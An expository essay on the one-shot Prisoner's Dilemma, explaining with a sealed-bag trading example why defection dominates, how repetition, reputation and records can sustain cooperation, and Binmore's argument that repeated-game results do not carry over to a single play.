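# The Single-Play Prisoner's Dilemma and Binmore's Argument Against Applying Repeated-Game Solutions to It

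## The game and what it means to play it once

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other has chosen. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Since the 1950s, economists, biologists, philosophers and political scientists have used the game to model situations in which people would gain from cooperating but have trouble doing it. Examples include trade without enforceable contracts and pricing among rival firms. The firms would all profit if prices stayed high, but each profits from undercutting the rest.

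A large part of this work concerns players who meet repeatedly. Cooperation can then be in each player's interest, because each can respond in later rounds to what the other did earlier. The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore argues that this result does not apply to a game played once, since the repeated game is a different game. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "played once" means, and its technical meaning is narrower than the everyday idea of a one-off meeting.

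### Two strangers and two bags

In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Hofstadter (1983) explained the game through the example of a trade. Two strangers, Adam and Eve, each own something the other wants. Each agrees to leave a sealed bag at one place in a forest and to pick up the other's bag at another. They will never meet or deal with each other again, and nobody else will hear of the trade. A player cooperates by leaving a full bag and defects by leaving an empty one.

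Suppose each trader values their own goods at 1 and the other's goods at 2. If both leave full bags, each ends up with goods worth 2. If both leave empty bags, each keeps their own goods, worth 1. A trader who leaves an empty bag and picks up a full one has both lots of goods, worth 3, and the other trader has nothing. In the table, Adam's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Eve cooperates (full bag) | Eve defects (empty bag) |
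|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates (full bag)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Adam defects (empty bag)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional names: T, the temptation, for defecting alone (3); R, the reward, for cooperating together (2); P, the punishment, for defecting together (1); and S, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating alone (0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order T > R > P > S. It also includes a story about two people swapping caps, with arithmetic like that of the bags. The same arithmetic yields this order for any exchange in which each side values the other's goods above its own.

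Only the order of the payoffs matters in a single play, so Hofstadter's traders, who get 4, 2, 0 and −1, face the same problem. People who study repetition usually add the condition that T + S is less than 2R. Here 3 + 0 is less than 4, so two players who took turns cheating each other would average 1.5 a round, less than the 2 they would get by always cooperating.

### Why both players defect

Adam does not know whether Eve will fill her bag. If she does, he gets 2 by filling his own and 3 by leaving it empty. If she does not, he gets 0 by filling his own and 1 by leaving it empty. Defecting is therefore his best reply, meaning the strategy that gives him the most, whatever Eve does. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. Eve's payoffs mirror Adam's, so defecting is dominant for her too.

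Adam gains nothing by trying to guess what Eve is like. Let *p* be his estimate of the probability that she leaves a full bag. Cooperating then gives him 2*p* on average, and defecting gives him 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is therefore better by 1, whatever *p* is. He needs to know only his own payoffs, not hers. The calculation does assume that *p* is the same in both sums, so that Eve is equally likely to leave a full bag whichever he chooses. That seems safe for two strangers who pack their bags separately, though some philosophers argue for cooperation by denying it.

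The pair of empty bags is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. In every other cell of the table, at least one trader gains by switching. If both leave full bags, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by leaving an empty one instead. If only one leaves a full bag, that trader can go from 0 to 1 by switching. If both leave empty bags, a trader who switches drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to. Choosing at random adds no other equilibrium, because any chance of leaving a full bag lowers a trader's average payoff.

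*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007), a lecture to the British Academy that uses these same four payoffs, gives two reasons for caring about equilibria. First, if a game has a rational solution that the players can work out, that solution must be an equilibrium, since a player who knew the other's rational choice would be foolish not to make the best reply to it. Second, a process that moves players towards higher payoffs, whether by learning or by natural selection, can stop only at an equilibrium. The first reason applies directly to people who play once. According to *Testing game theory*, John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, gave two interpretations of it in his doctoral dissertation, and in one of them rational players who know each other's preferences and rationality play the game exactly once.

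Adam and Eve both prefer exchanging full bags, which gives each a payoff of 2, to exchanging empty ones, which gives each 1. Both know this in advance, and they have even agreed to the trade. But nothing enforces the agreement, and promising to leave a full bag doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

### What the payoffs measure

Adam and Eve need not be greedy to leave empty bags. A payoff, or utility, is a number that represents a player's preferences over the possible outcomes, whatever those preferences are about. Binmore takes these numbers to summarise the choices a person makes or would make, a view known as revealed preference. On that view, the theory requires only that players pursue their goals consistently.

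Suppose Adam is buying medicine for one village and Eve is buying food for another. Neither will keep anything, and each cares only about the village that sent them. If each village values the other's goods at twice its own, the payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Adam and Eve are in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither is selfish.

Now suppose that Adam cares about Eve's gains as much as his own, so that his payoff is the sum of what they both end up with. Two full bags are worth 4 to him, two empty bags are worth 2, and either of the lopsided outcomes is worth 3. He prefers to leave a full bag whether Eve's is full (4 against 3) or empty (3 against 2). Cooperating is now his dominant strategy, so he is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the forest and the bags are the same as before.

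The goods or money at stake do not determine which game people are playing. The claim that decent people would cooperate may be true and still not apply to the game in the table, because the payoffs there already include whatever concern the players have for each other. This matters for experiments, where the researcher controls the money but can only infer the preferences.

### Single plays, repeated games and a series of strangers

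A single-play, or one-shot, game is played only once, and, more importantly, what the players do in it does not affect how anyone behaves towards them later.

Hofstadter then changes his story so that the traders agree to exchange bags every month for as long as they both live. This is a repeated game, a larger game made of many rounds between the same players, whose moves can depend on earlier rounds. Adam no longer has just two strategies. Even if the trade took place only twice, he would need a first move, a second move in case Eve's first bag was full, and a second move in case it was empty, which makes eight possible plans. Over many months the number becomes enormous. The case for defecting also becomes less simple. Leaving an empty bag in January still gains Adam 1 that month, but Eve may stop leaving full bags from February on. Whether he comes out ahead depends on how she responds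 and how much he cares about later months. Hofstadter also supposes that, after years of honest trade, Adam learns in confidence that Eve is ill and will probably die within a month or two. The surer he is that the next exchange is the last, the stronger his reason to leave an empty bag, because he expects fewer future bags that she could withhold.

In another version of the story, Adam again trades every month, but each time with a new stranger who has heard nothing about him and will tell nobody afterwards. Each trade is therefore a single play. After a year he will have a fair idea of how often strangers leave full bags, but this only improves his estimate of *p*. It gives him no reason to play differently, because defecting gains him 1 at every value of *p*. If he defects in all twelve months, he ends up 12 ahead of where he would have been by cooperating throughout, whatever the strangers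 did.

Laboratory researchers use this arrangement to let people become familiar with a single-play game without turning it into a repeated one. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz play 32 one-minute periods, with a new random and anonymous match each period. In some sessions, only the final choice in each period counted, and neither player saw the other's choice until the period ended. In others, with the same payoffs and matching procedure, each pair played eight short rounds within the minute and saw the result of each. Once behaviour had settled, after about twelve periods, joint cooperation was zero in the single-decision sessions and about 30 percent in the eight-round sessions. Each student in the single-decision sessions had only nine possible partners, so the same two people must often have met more than once.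 But they could not tell when this happened, so neither could reward or punish the other for an earlier choice.

The opposite case is a pair who deal with each other only once but do so in public. Binmore describes the diamond market in Antwerp, where traders hand each other stones to examine without a written contract or any attempt to watch the person holding them. The market shuts out anyone suspected of misconduct. Suppose that a particular buyer and seller will never deal with each other again. In the terms of the table, a trader who walks off with a stone still gets 3 instead of 2 today, but he also loses future trade with everybody else. For someone who makes a living in the market, that loss is far larger than the extra 1. The deal is one move in a bigger game that includes the rest of the market, and the table leaves out most of its consequences.

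Counting meetings is therefore a poor test of whether a game is a single play. Two people may meet several times and still be in a new single play each time, if neither can recognise the other and nobody else is keeping track. Even a one-time meeting is not a single play if future partners are watching.

### The hundred-round experiment

People have confused the repeated game with the single play since the game was invented. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy, wanted to know whether real people would arrive at the Nash equilibrium. They persuaded two colleagues to play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times. The stakes were pennies and the payoffs were not symmetrical, but each man had a dominant strategy, and each would have earned half a penny more per round if both cooperated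 than if both defected. Later that year the mathematician Albert Tucker made up a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, so that he could explain the game to an audience of psychologists. The game takes its name from that story.

*The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow of the Future* (Skyrms, 2022) reports that the two men both cooperated in 60 of the hundred rounds and both defected in only 14. Flood's aim, he wrote in *Some Experimental Games* (1958), was to explore how far such theories applied to people's actual behaviour. He concluded that the equilibrium was unlikely to be "in any realistic sense the correct solution".

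Nash read a draft and disagreed. He wrote that the experiment amounted to having the men play "one large multimove game", with far too much interaction between rounds to treat them as a hundred independent games. A strategy in the large game is a complete plan of action, including reactions to the other player's earlier moves, and the men may have cooperated in round 20 because of what they expected in round 21. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if two sophisticated players fail to defect throughout the repeated game, this does not imply that defecting would be irrational for them in a single play.

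In his reply to Flood, Nash accepted that, strictly speaking, the equilibrium of the hundred-round game was still to defect in every round, and that the two men had not done so. He argued that nobody could reason properly through a hundred rounds, and that players would behave roughly as they would in a game with no fixed end, where cooperation can be an equilibrium. The experiment is therefore evidence, from one pair of players, about how people handle a long game. Because the men never played a single-round game, we can't learn from it how people play the game once.

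Binmore makes the same separation and applies it to the decades of work on repeated games that followed Nash's note. People may have good reason to cooperate when they will meet again or when others are watching. The question is whether any of those reasons still apply when neither is true. If none do, a practical question remains about how people who play only once can avoid getting 1 each when they could have had 2 each.

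## How repetition and reputation support cooperation

The usual explanation for cooperation among self-interested people is that they expect to deal with each other again. The philosopher David Hume gave this explanation in the eighteenth century. "I learn to do service to another, without bearing him any real kindness," he wrote. He expected the other man to return the service in the hope of getting another. Once helped, the other man does his part because he can foresee what will follow if he refuses. Hume also wrote that people return services to keep up good relations "with me or others", which extends the idea from a fixed pair to a person's reputation.

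Binmore credits Hume with the discovery and notes that it was made again by game theorists in the early 1950s, the biologist Robert Trivers in 1971 and the political scientist Robert Axelrod in 1984. Trivers applied it to animals, which don't need foresight to cooperate because natural selection can favour helping those who help in return. Binmore's example is the vampire bat, which is likely to die if it goes about sixty hours without feeding. Hungry bats beg blood from roostmates, and even unrelated bats will share, but they are much more likely to share with a bat that has fed them before. Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which were won by tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

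### When the threat to stop cooperating is enough

Suppose Adam and Eve exchange bags every month, with no fixed last month, and both use the grim strategy, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on the discount factor *d*, the weight from 0 to 1 that a player puts on next month's payoff relative to this month's. It can also reflect the chance that the trade continues. If Adam values a payoff next month 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now, and there is a 0.8 chance that the trade continues, then *d* is 0.72.

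If Adam always leaves a full bag, he gets 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − *d*). If he leaves an empty bag this month, he gets 3 now. Eve never leaves another full bag, so the best he can do from then on is to leave empty ones too and get 1 a month. His total is 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. Adam gains 1 once by cheating and loses 1 in every later month. When *d* is 1/2, the later losses count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to the 1 he gained. Waiting to cheat later doesn't help him, because he will face the same choice then.

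With the conventional names for the payoffs, the same steps give

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is the drop from the cheat's payoff to the payoff under punishment. Cooperation requires more patience when the temptation to cheat is bigger and less when the punishment is harsher. S, the payoff for cooperating while the other player cheats, does not appear because a player considering cheating a grim player never receives it.

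A threshold of 1/2 is not very demanding. If *d* reflects only the chance of another month, the pair can expect two exchanges on average, counting the present one. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, also gets a threshold of 1/2 from different payoffs, and points out that it corresponds to an interest rate of 100 percent per round. Few people discount the next month that steeply.

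The threat also has to be one that Eve would carry out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma she would, because once both players expect empty bags for ever, each one's best reply is to leave an empty bag. The bad outcome of the single play therefore makes the threat credible in the repeated game. Tit-for-tat's threat is less credible. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium from the same threshold of 1/2, but Rasmussen explains that punishing a single lapse would start an endless alternation of cheating and being cheated, so the injured player would usually do better to overlook it.

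Punishment does not have to last forever. Suppose both traders leave empty bags for two months after any cheating and then start again. A trader who cheats gains 1 and then loses *d* + *d*², so *d* must be at least about 0.62 to deter cheating. With three months of punishment, about 0.54 is enough. Binmore sees the grim strategy in the Antwerp diamond market, which shuts out suspected cheats for good. But he thinks people rarely use it among insiders, where the next offender may be a friend or oneself. The usual penalty among insiders is a slightly gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned a little away.

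### The folk theorem

Game theorists generalised this reasoning in the early 1950s. Several reached the result independently, which is why it is called the folk theorem. It depends on each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can hold him to when he defends himself as well as he can. In the bag exchange this is 1, because the worst Eve can do is leave empty bags, and Adam can then get 1 by leaving empty bags himself. In Fudenberg and Maskin's (1986) version, from *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than his minimax payoff.

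The proof relies on punishment. All players make the moves that produce a chosen outcome until one of them deviates, and from then on the others hold that player to his minimax payoff. He gains for one round but loses in every round after it. If *d* is close enough to 1, the losses outweigh the gain, so nobody deviates.

In some games, punishing another player also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so the punisher might prefer not to do it. For two-player games, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both players punish each other for a set number of rounds after either one deviates. A player who fails to carry out the punishment is punished in turn.

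Full cooperation is only one of the outcomes that the theorem allows. Suppose Eve leaves a full bag every month, while Adam leaves a full bag for two months and an empty one in the third. He averages 7/3 a month and she averages 4/3. Eve knows that Adam will cheat her every third month, but if she objects, both fall back to 1 a month. This arrangement is an equilibrium if *d* is at least about 0.83. Leaving empty bags every month is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain, and people still need a way to settle on one of very many equilibria. Binmore thinks that human ideas of fairness evolved for this purpose.

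### When everyone knows which round is last

These results depend on the players not knowing which round is the last. Suppose Adam and Eve both know that they will exchange bags exactly ten times. No exchange follows the tenth, so it is a single play, and both leave empty bags. In the ninth, both know that the tenth bags will be empty whatever they do now, so neither can reward or punish the other, and they leave empty bags again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth exchange and so on back to the first, so they never cooperate.

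According to Rasmussen, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game with a known length leads to defection in every round. Unlike in the single play, however, always defecting is not a dominant strategy. If Eve were using the grim strategy, Adam would get 12 over ten months by always defecting, but 21 by cooperating for nine months and cheating in the tenth. But Eve can also work out that Adam would gain by cheating in the tenth month.

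Cooperation can still unravel when the players do not know which round will be the last. If Adam and Eve know that the trade will end at some unknown point within ten years, the last possible month is a single play, and the argument runs backwards from there. Rasmussen contrasts this with a constant chance of ending, which leaves the players with as much to look forward to as they had at the start, however long the trade has already lasted.

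This result is awkward for the standard explanation because real people do not live for ever. It also fits badly with experiments in which people often cooperate for much of a long but finite game. Nash suggested one way out in his note to Flood, which described grim strategies in the hundred-round game as "very nearly at equilibrium". With the bag payoffs, two grim players get 200 each over a hundred rounds. The best either can do against the other is to cheat in the last round and get 201, an improvement of 0.01 per round. The economist Roy Radner later developed this into a theory of approximate equilibria, in which players ignore very small gains. Cooperation can then last through most of a long game. The theory is less convincing near the end, since in the final round the gain from cheating is 1 out of a possible 3, which is not small.

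Another way to explain cooperation is to question whether the number of rounds is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. This is a strong condition, and some doubt about a common end date may be realistic. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages...* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible.

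### A little doubt about the other player

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) presents the best-known solution, which keeps the fixed number of rounds but changes what the players know about each other. In the bag exchange, Eve thinks there is a small probability *q* that Adam can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, he is a rational player with the usual payoffs. Both know the number of rounds and care about all rounds equally.

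Suppose Adam is rational. If he leaves an empty bag after Eve has left a full one, he shows Eve that he is rational, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. Once both know this, the unravelling argument applies, and each gets 1 a month until the end. Adam therefore benefits from his reputation only as long as he behaves like a tit-for-tat player.

The value of Adam's reputation depends on what Eve can gain if he might be a tit-for-tat player. With 100 rounds left and a probability *q* of 0.1 that he is one, she could cooperate until he first cheats and defect from then on. Compared with joint defection, she gets 1 more per round if he is a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 in total if he is not. Her average gain is at least 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1, or 9.1, so she must do at least that well in any equilibrium. A player who uses tit-for-tat never finishes more than 3 behind his opponent,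 so Adam can secure most of this gain for himself by imitating one, whereas cheating would bring him a small gain now and forfeit the rest.

Kreps and colleagues prove that, with the bag payoffs, a rational Adam is certain to play tit-for-tat as long as more than 8/*q* + 2 rounds remain, which is 82 rounds when *q* is 0.1. They say their bounds are not tight, so cooperation may last well beyond that point. They also show that the number of rounds in which anybody defects has an upper limit that depends on *q* but not on the length of the game. Nearly every round of a long enough game is therefore cooperative, even if both players are perfectly rational.

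Cooperation can continue even if Eve knows that Adam is rational, as long as he isn't sure that she knows. He keeps pretending in the hope of deceiving her, and she acts as if he had succeeded because this is better for her too. In another version, each player suspects that the other might prefer returning cooperation to exploiting it. This can also support cooperation until near the end of the game, but only if both players have the suspicion, and even then defecting throughout remains an equilibrium.

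The result depends on what the players are unsure about. Fudenberg and Maskin found that by choosing the right kind of irrationality, they could get practically any outcome the folk theorem allows, however small the probability that a player is irrational. A slight suspicion that Adam plays tit-for-tat leads to cooperation, but an equally slight suspicion of some other kind could lead to the arrangement in which he cheats Eve every third month. The model explains how cooperation can survive a known last round, but anyone who uses it to predict cooperation has to say why people would suspect each other of playing tit-for-tat in particular.

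### Changing partners

When people may not meet again, as in much of ordinary life, the explanation for cooperation has to rely on other members of the community. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) describes a study of rural western Kenya by the economists Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty. In areas with more ethnic diversity, primary schools were worse funded, wells were worse maintained, and school committee minutes recorded less pressure on parents who fell behind with fees. Miguel and Gugerty's explanation is that people can put pressure on members of their own group more easily than on outsiders, because they have many other dealings with them.

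*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992), an early theoretical paper, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only his own experience. Members are paired at random each round, and nobody recognises his partner or hears about other people's exchanges. Everyone cooperates until he takes part in an exchange where either person defects, and he defects from then on. If Adam cheats one stranger, that stranger cheats the next person he meets, who cheats somebody else, until defection spreads through the group and comes back to Adam.

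Suppose that in a group of four, Adam cheats Eve in January, and from February both of them leave empty bags. They have a one-in-three chance of meeting each other in February, in which case the other two traders keep cooperating for now. Otherwise each of them cheats one of the other two, and by March nobody leaves full bags. On average, Adam loses by cheating if 2*d*² + 3*d* is at least 3, which requires *d* to be at least about 0.69. This threshold is higher than the 1/2 for a fixed pair because Adam will probably get to cheat a second honest trader before anyone leaves him an empty bag.

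In the earlier example, nothing the monthly strangers did after meeting Adam could affect anyone he would meet later. In Kandori's model, however, the group is closed, so the harm Adam does eventually affects him too. The whole series of exchanges is one large repeated game, even though the players cannot recognise each other.

Group size matters less than one might expect, because the number of defectors grows exponentially at first. But Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, points out that one defection is enough to destroy cooperation altogether, and that a player who sees an early defection may not want to defect in turn. If Eve thinks that defection has reached only her and Adam, she may do better to keep cooperating and slow its spread. Kandori could rule this out only by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector suffers a very large loss, and in a large group the loss has to be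 implausibly large.

The economist Glenn Ellison solved both problems in 1994 by adding an occasional amnesty. After each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all go back to cooperating. This weakens the punishment for cheating, but it also means players gain less from slowing the spread of defection. Ellison proved that if players are patient, there is a level of punishment at which nobody wants to start defecting and anybody who has seen a defection is willing to defect too. With these amnesties, accidental defections do little harm if they are rare.

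Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved a result in 2020 about anonymous groups in which each member has some small, independent chance of always defecting. If the group is large enough, every equilibrium gives an average payoff close to that of joint defection, no matter how patient the other players are. One more defector among many hardly changes what anyone experiences, so a rational player could also defect without provoking much reaction. Letting players recognise each other does not help if any particular pair rarely meets. Gossip helps because partners who tell each other what they think of everybody else before they play give the group enough information to single out the people who cheat. Wolitzky concludes that the early models underestimated how much people need to know.

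### What a record has to show

In very large populations, such as the users of an online marketplace, gossip is not enough, so people rely on records. Kandori also showed that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with their conduct. Later researchers have studied how much information such a label must contain.

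*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that a list of a trader's own past moves is often not enough to support cooperation. Suppose Eve's record shows that she once left an empty bag. She may have cheated an honest trader, or she may have been protecting herself against a known cheat. If the record contains only her own moves, the empty bag damages her standing equally in both cases.

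With the bag payoffs, this undermines cooperation. Leaving an empty bag gains Eve 1 and harms her reputation by the same amount whether her partner's bag is full or empty. So if she has a definite preference between leaving a full bag and an empty one, it is the same for honest traders and cheats. If nobody treats the two differently, there is no reason to protect a good record. Clark and colleagues prove that the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player would lose by changing any move, is for everyone always to defect. The proof covers every Prisoner's Dilemma in which the gain from defecting on a cooperator is at least as large as the gain from defecting on a defector.

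The remedy is to record what the partner did as well. Eve then stays in good standing as long as each of her exchanges was either two full bags or two empty ones. Traders in good standing leave full bags for each other and empty ones for anybody in bad standing. When Eve meets someone in bad standing, both leave empty bags and she keeps her good standing. If she cheats a trader in good standing, one bag is empty and the other full, so she loses it. With long-lived players and few recording errors, this is enough for nearly full cooperation. Nobody needs to know the standing of Eve's earlier partners, or anything about the people those partners had met.

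Clark and colleagues compare eBay, where users see nothing about how a seller's earlier customers behaved, with Airbnb, where users can see the feedback a person left for others. Real rating systems have other problems. Wolitzky describes evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 retaliated against buyers who gave them bad ratings, which would have discouraged honest reports. In 2008 eBay restricted how sellers could rate buyers. People with bad ratings can also leave and come back under a new name, so newcomers may have to accept worse terms for a while.

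*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies players who can hide parts of their own record, in Prisoner's Dilemmas where defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. Some cooperation survives if players expect to stay in the community for an intermediate length of time, but it disappears as their expected stay becomes very long. This reverses the usual result, in which a longer future makes cooperation easier.

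Cooperation is possible even without records if partners can choose to stay together. They can't cooperate from the start, because a trader could then cheat, leave and find a new victim every month. Wolitzky describes equilibria in which new partners both defect for a time before they cooperate. With the bag payoffs and a 0.9 chance that each partnership lasts another month, two months of empty bags are enough to make staying and trading honestly the better choice, because a cheat would have to go through those months again with every new partner.

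### A future, observation and patience

All these models need a later round in which someone can respond to what a player does now. In the 1982 model, the number of later rounds is limited and known, but there must be enough of them to make a reputation worth keeping. The person who responds need not be the one who was cheated, but their actions must affect the cheater.

That person must also be able to learn about past conduct. Direct experience is enough for a fixed pair, and in Kandori's closed group it can be enough for everybody. In larger and less reliable populations, people need gossip or records, and the records may have to show both that someone defected and why.

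Finally, players must care enough about later rounds. The discount factor must be at least 1/2 for two grim players with the bag payoffs, about 0.69 in the group of four, and higher for some less equal arrangements. If no later round can depend on what Adam does now, the discount factor is effectively zero, and the condition for the grim strategy becomes 2 ≥ 3, which is false.

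## Binmore's argument that repeated-game solutions do not apply to a single play

People who hear that game theory recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma often object that computer simulations have shown cooperation evolving in it. Binmore replies in *Game Theory* (2007), an introduction for general readers, that such critics have usually confused the game with its "indefinitely repeated cousin", in which cooperation is an equilibrium. His full argument is spread across several books and papers and has five steps.

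1. Payoffs record choices. Adam gets 3 for leaving an empty bag and 2 for leaving a full one when Eve's bag is full, because he would leave an empty bag if he knew that hers was full. He gets 1 rather than 0 when her bag is empty because he would leave an empty bag if he knew that too.
2. Adam does not know what Eve has done, but he would make the same choice in either case. If he is consistent, he leaves an empty bag.
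3. Two people who trade repeatedly are playing a different game, with other strategies and other payoffs.
4. Cooperating can be a best reply in that game, but only because defecting now brings a loss later.
5. A single play has no later rounds, so the reason in step 4 is missing. The best-reply test that supported cooperation in the repeated game now recommends defecting.

Steps 1 and 2 concern what a rational player does in a single play. The other three concern whether results about repeated games give anyone a reason to act differently. Someone can reject the first two steps and still accept the other three.

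### Where the payoffs come from

In Binmore's account, which uses revealed preference, choices come before payoffs. An economist sees what Adam does in some situations, checks that his choices are consistent, and assigns numbers that describe them. The numbers then help to predict what he will do in other situations. Leaving an empty bag is therefore assigned 3 rather than 2 because Adam chooses it, whereas most people would suppose that he chooses it because 3 is more than 2. In *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, Binmore stresses that economists don't think people have "little utility generators in their heads".

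For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the relevant situations involve only one decision-maker. Suppose Adam reaches the forest late, finds Eve's full bag, and must decide whether to fill his own. If he leaves it empty, the economist gives that outcome a higher number than the exchange of two full bags. The economist then repeats the exercise for the case where Eve's bag is empty.

This puts the outcomes in order but does not fix the sizes of the numbers, which matter for calculations about repeated games. To fix them, Binmore uses a method invented by the mathematician John von Neumann, which measures how much people want something by the risks they will take to get it. Adam's best outcome, in which only he leaves an empty bag, has a payoff of 3, and his worst has a payoff of 0. Giving the exchange of two full bags a payoff of 2 then means that Adam is indifferent between that exchange and a lottery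 ticket with a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst.

Critics often object that real people would not defect on someone they knew had cooperated. In the original story about prisoners, for instance, a gangster might stay silent out of loyalty or fear. Binmore answers that such a person would not be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the game is defined by its payoff table and the story only illustrates it. If Adam would fill his bag after finding that Eve had filled hers, his payoff for cheating her must be lower than the 2 he gets when both fill their bags, so the table has to change.

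### How the repeated game differs

In a single play, Adam has two strategies. If he trades with Eve twice, he has eight plans when his second move can depend only on what she did the first time. Game theorists usually require a strategy to cover what Adam will do even if he departs from his own plan, so he needs a second move for each of the four ways the first exchange could have gone. With two choices for each move, that gives him 2 × 2⁴, or 32, pure strategies, meaning strategies that involve no randomising. Even on the narrower count, the number grows very quickly. Rasmussen notes that five rounds give each player more than two billion strategies (2³¹).

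Leaving a full bag is therefore a single move in the repeated game, not a strategy, and many strategies include it. The theory of repeated games supports a conditional plan, such as the grim strategy. Adam can't carry out such a plan in a single play, because the game ends before he can respond to anything. The grim strategy, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation then all amount to leaving a full bag, which gives him a payoff 1 lower than leaving an empty one.

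The payoffs also change. Suppose Adam and Eve each consider only two plans, the grim strategy and always defecting, and that the discount factor *d* is 3/4. Adding up the discounted monthly payoffs gives this table.

| | Eve plays grim | Eve always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays grim** | 8, 8 | 3, 6 |
| **Adam always defects** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Always defecting no longer dominates. If Eve plays grim, Adam gets 8 by playing grim too and 6 by always defecting. If she always defects, he gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by playing grim. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to play grim, and also for both to always defect. Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of two hunters who agree to hunt a stag together but may each go off after a hare. Each hunter wants to cooperate if the other will, so the problem is whether they can trust each other.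 Trust would not help in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because Adam gains by defecting even if he is certain that Eve will cooperate.

It is correct to conclude from the second table that cooperation can be rational, but it would be a mistake to apply that conclusion to the first. Binmore says that fallacies about the Prisoner's Dilemma often involve this mistake, which he describes as "a correct analysis of the wrong game".

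The two tables are related, though. Always defecting becomes dominant when *d* falls below 1/2, and when *d* is 0, the second table has the same payoffs as the original game.

### Why repetition and reputation fail together

The condition for the grim strategy cannot hold in a single play, and the same is true of every other way of rewarding cooperation later. Suppose Eve's bag is full, and let *V* be the value next month of everything that Adam can then expect if he cooperates now, and *W* its value if he defects. He gets 2 + *dV* by cooperating and 3 + *dW* by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good only if

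*d*(*V* − *W*) ≥ 1.

Every method of supporting cooperation in a repeated game works by making *V* larger than *W*. Eve can do this herself by withholding later bags. In the Antwerp diamond market, other traders shut out the cheat, and in an online marketplace, future partners can see the cheat's record. All these methods act through the same term, so if *d* is 0, the left-hand side is 0, however harsh the punishment and whoever would carry it out. Reputation therefore cannot replace repetition, because it also needs a later round.

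The condition can fail even if Adam is very patient and *d* is close to 1. If he trades with a new stranger every month and nobody passes on any news, his later prospects are the same whatever he does now, so *V* equals *W* and the left-hand side is again 0. Binmore warns that people easily confuse this arrangement with a repeated game, and says that selfish players in it have no reason to consider reciprocity or reputation.

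Promises and threats don't secure cooperation in a single play either. Nothing enforces a promise to cooperate, and, as Binmore explains in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), Adam needs a continuing relationship with Eve to threaten that he will stop scratching her back if she won't scratch his.

In both the single-play and the repeated game, Binmore asks which strategy is a best reply, and he gets different answers because the games are different. The proof of the folk theorem relies on players making best replies, so a critic cannot consistently use the theorem to defend cooperation in a single play while rejecting best replies there. Some philosophers, including David Gauthier, reject best-reply reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they then need an argument that does not depend on repetition.

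### What Binmore does not claim

Readers have often taken Binmore to assume that people are selfish. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, argues that Binmore's theory of justice depends on people having purely self-regarding preferences. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, replies that he does not deny that people care about others. He traces this concern to natural selection, which favours helping relatives because they share genes. Human ancestors lived in small groups where everyone was related in some way, and Binmore thinks this is why most people will make small sacrifices even for strangers. He thinks only a few will regularly make large ones.

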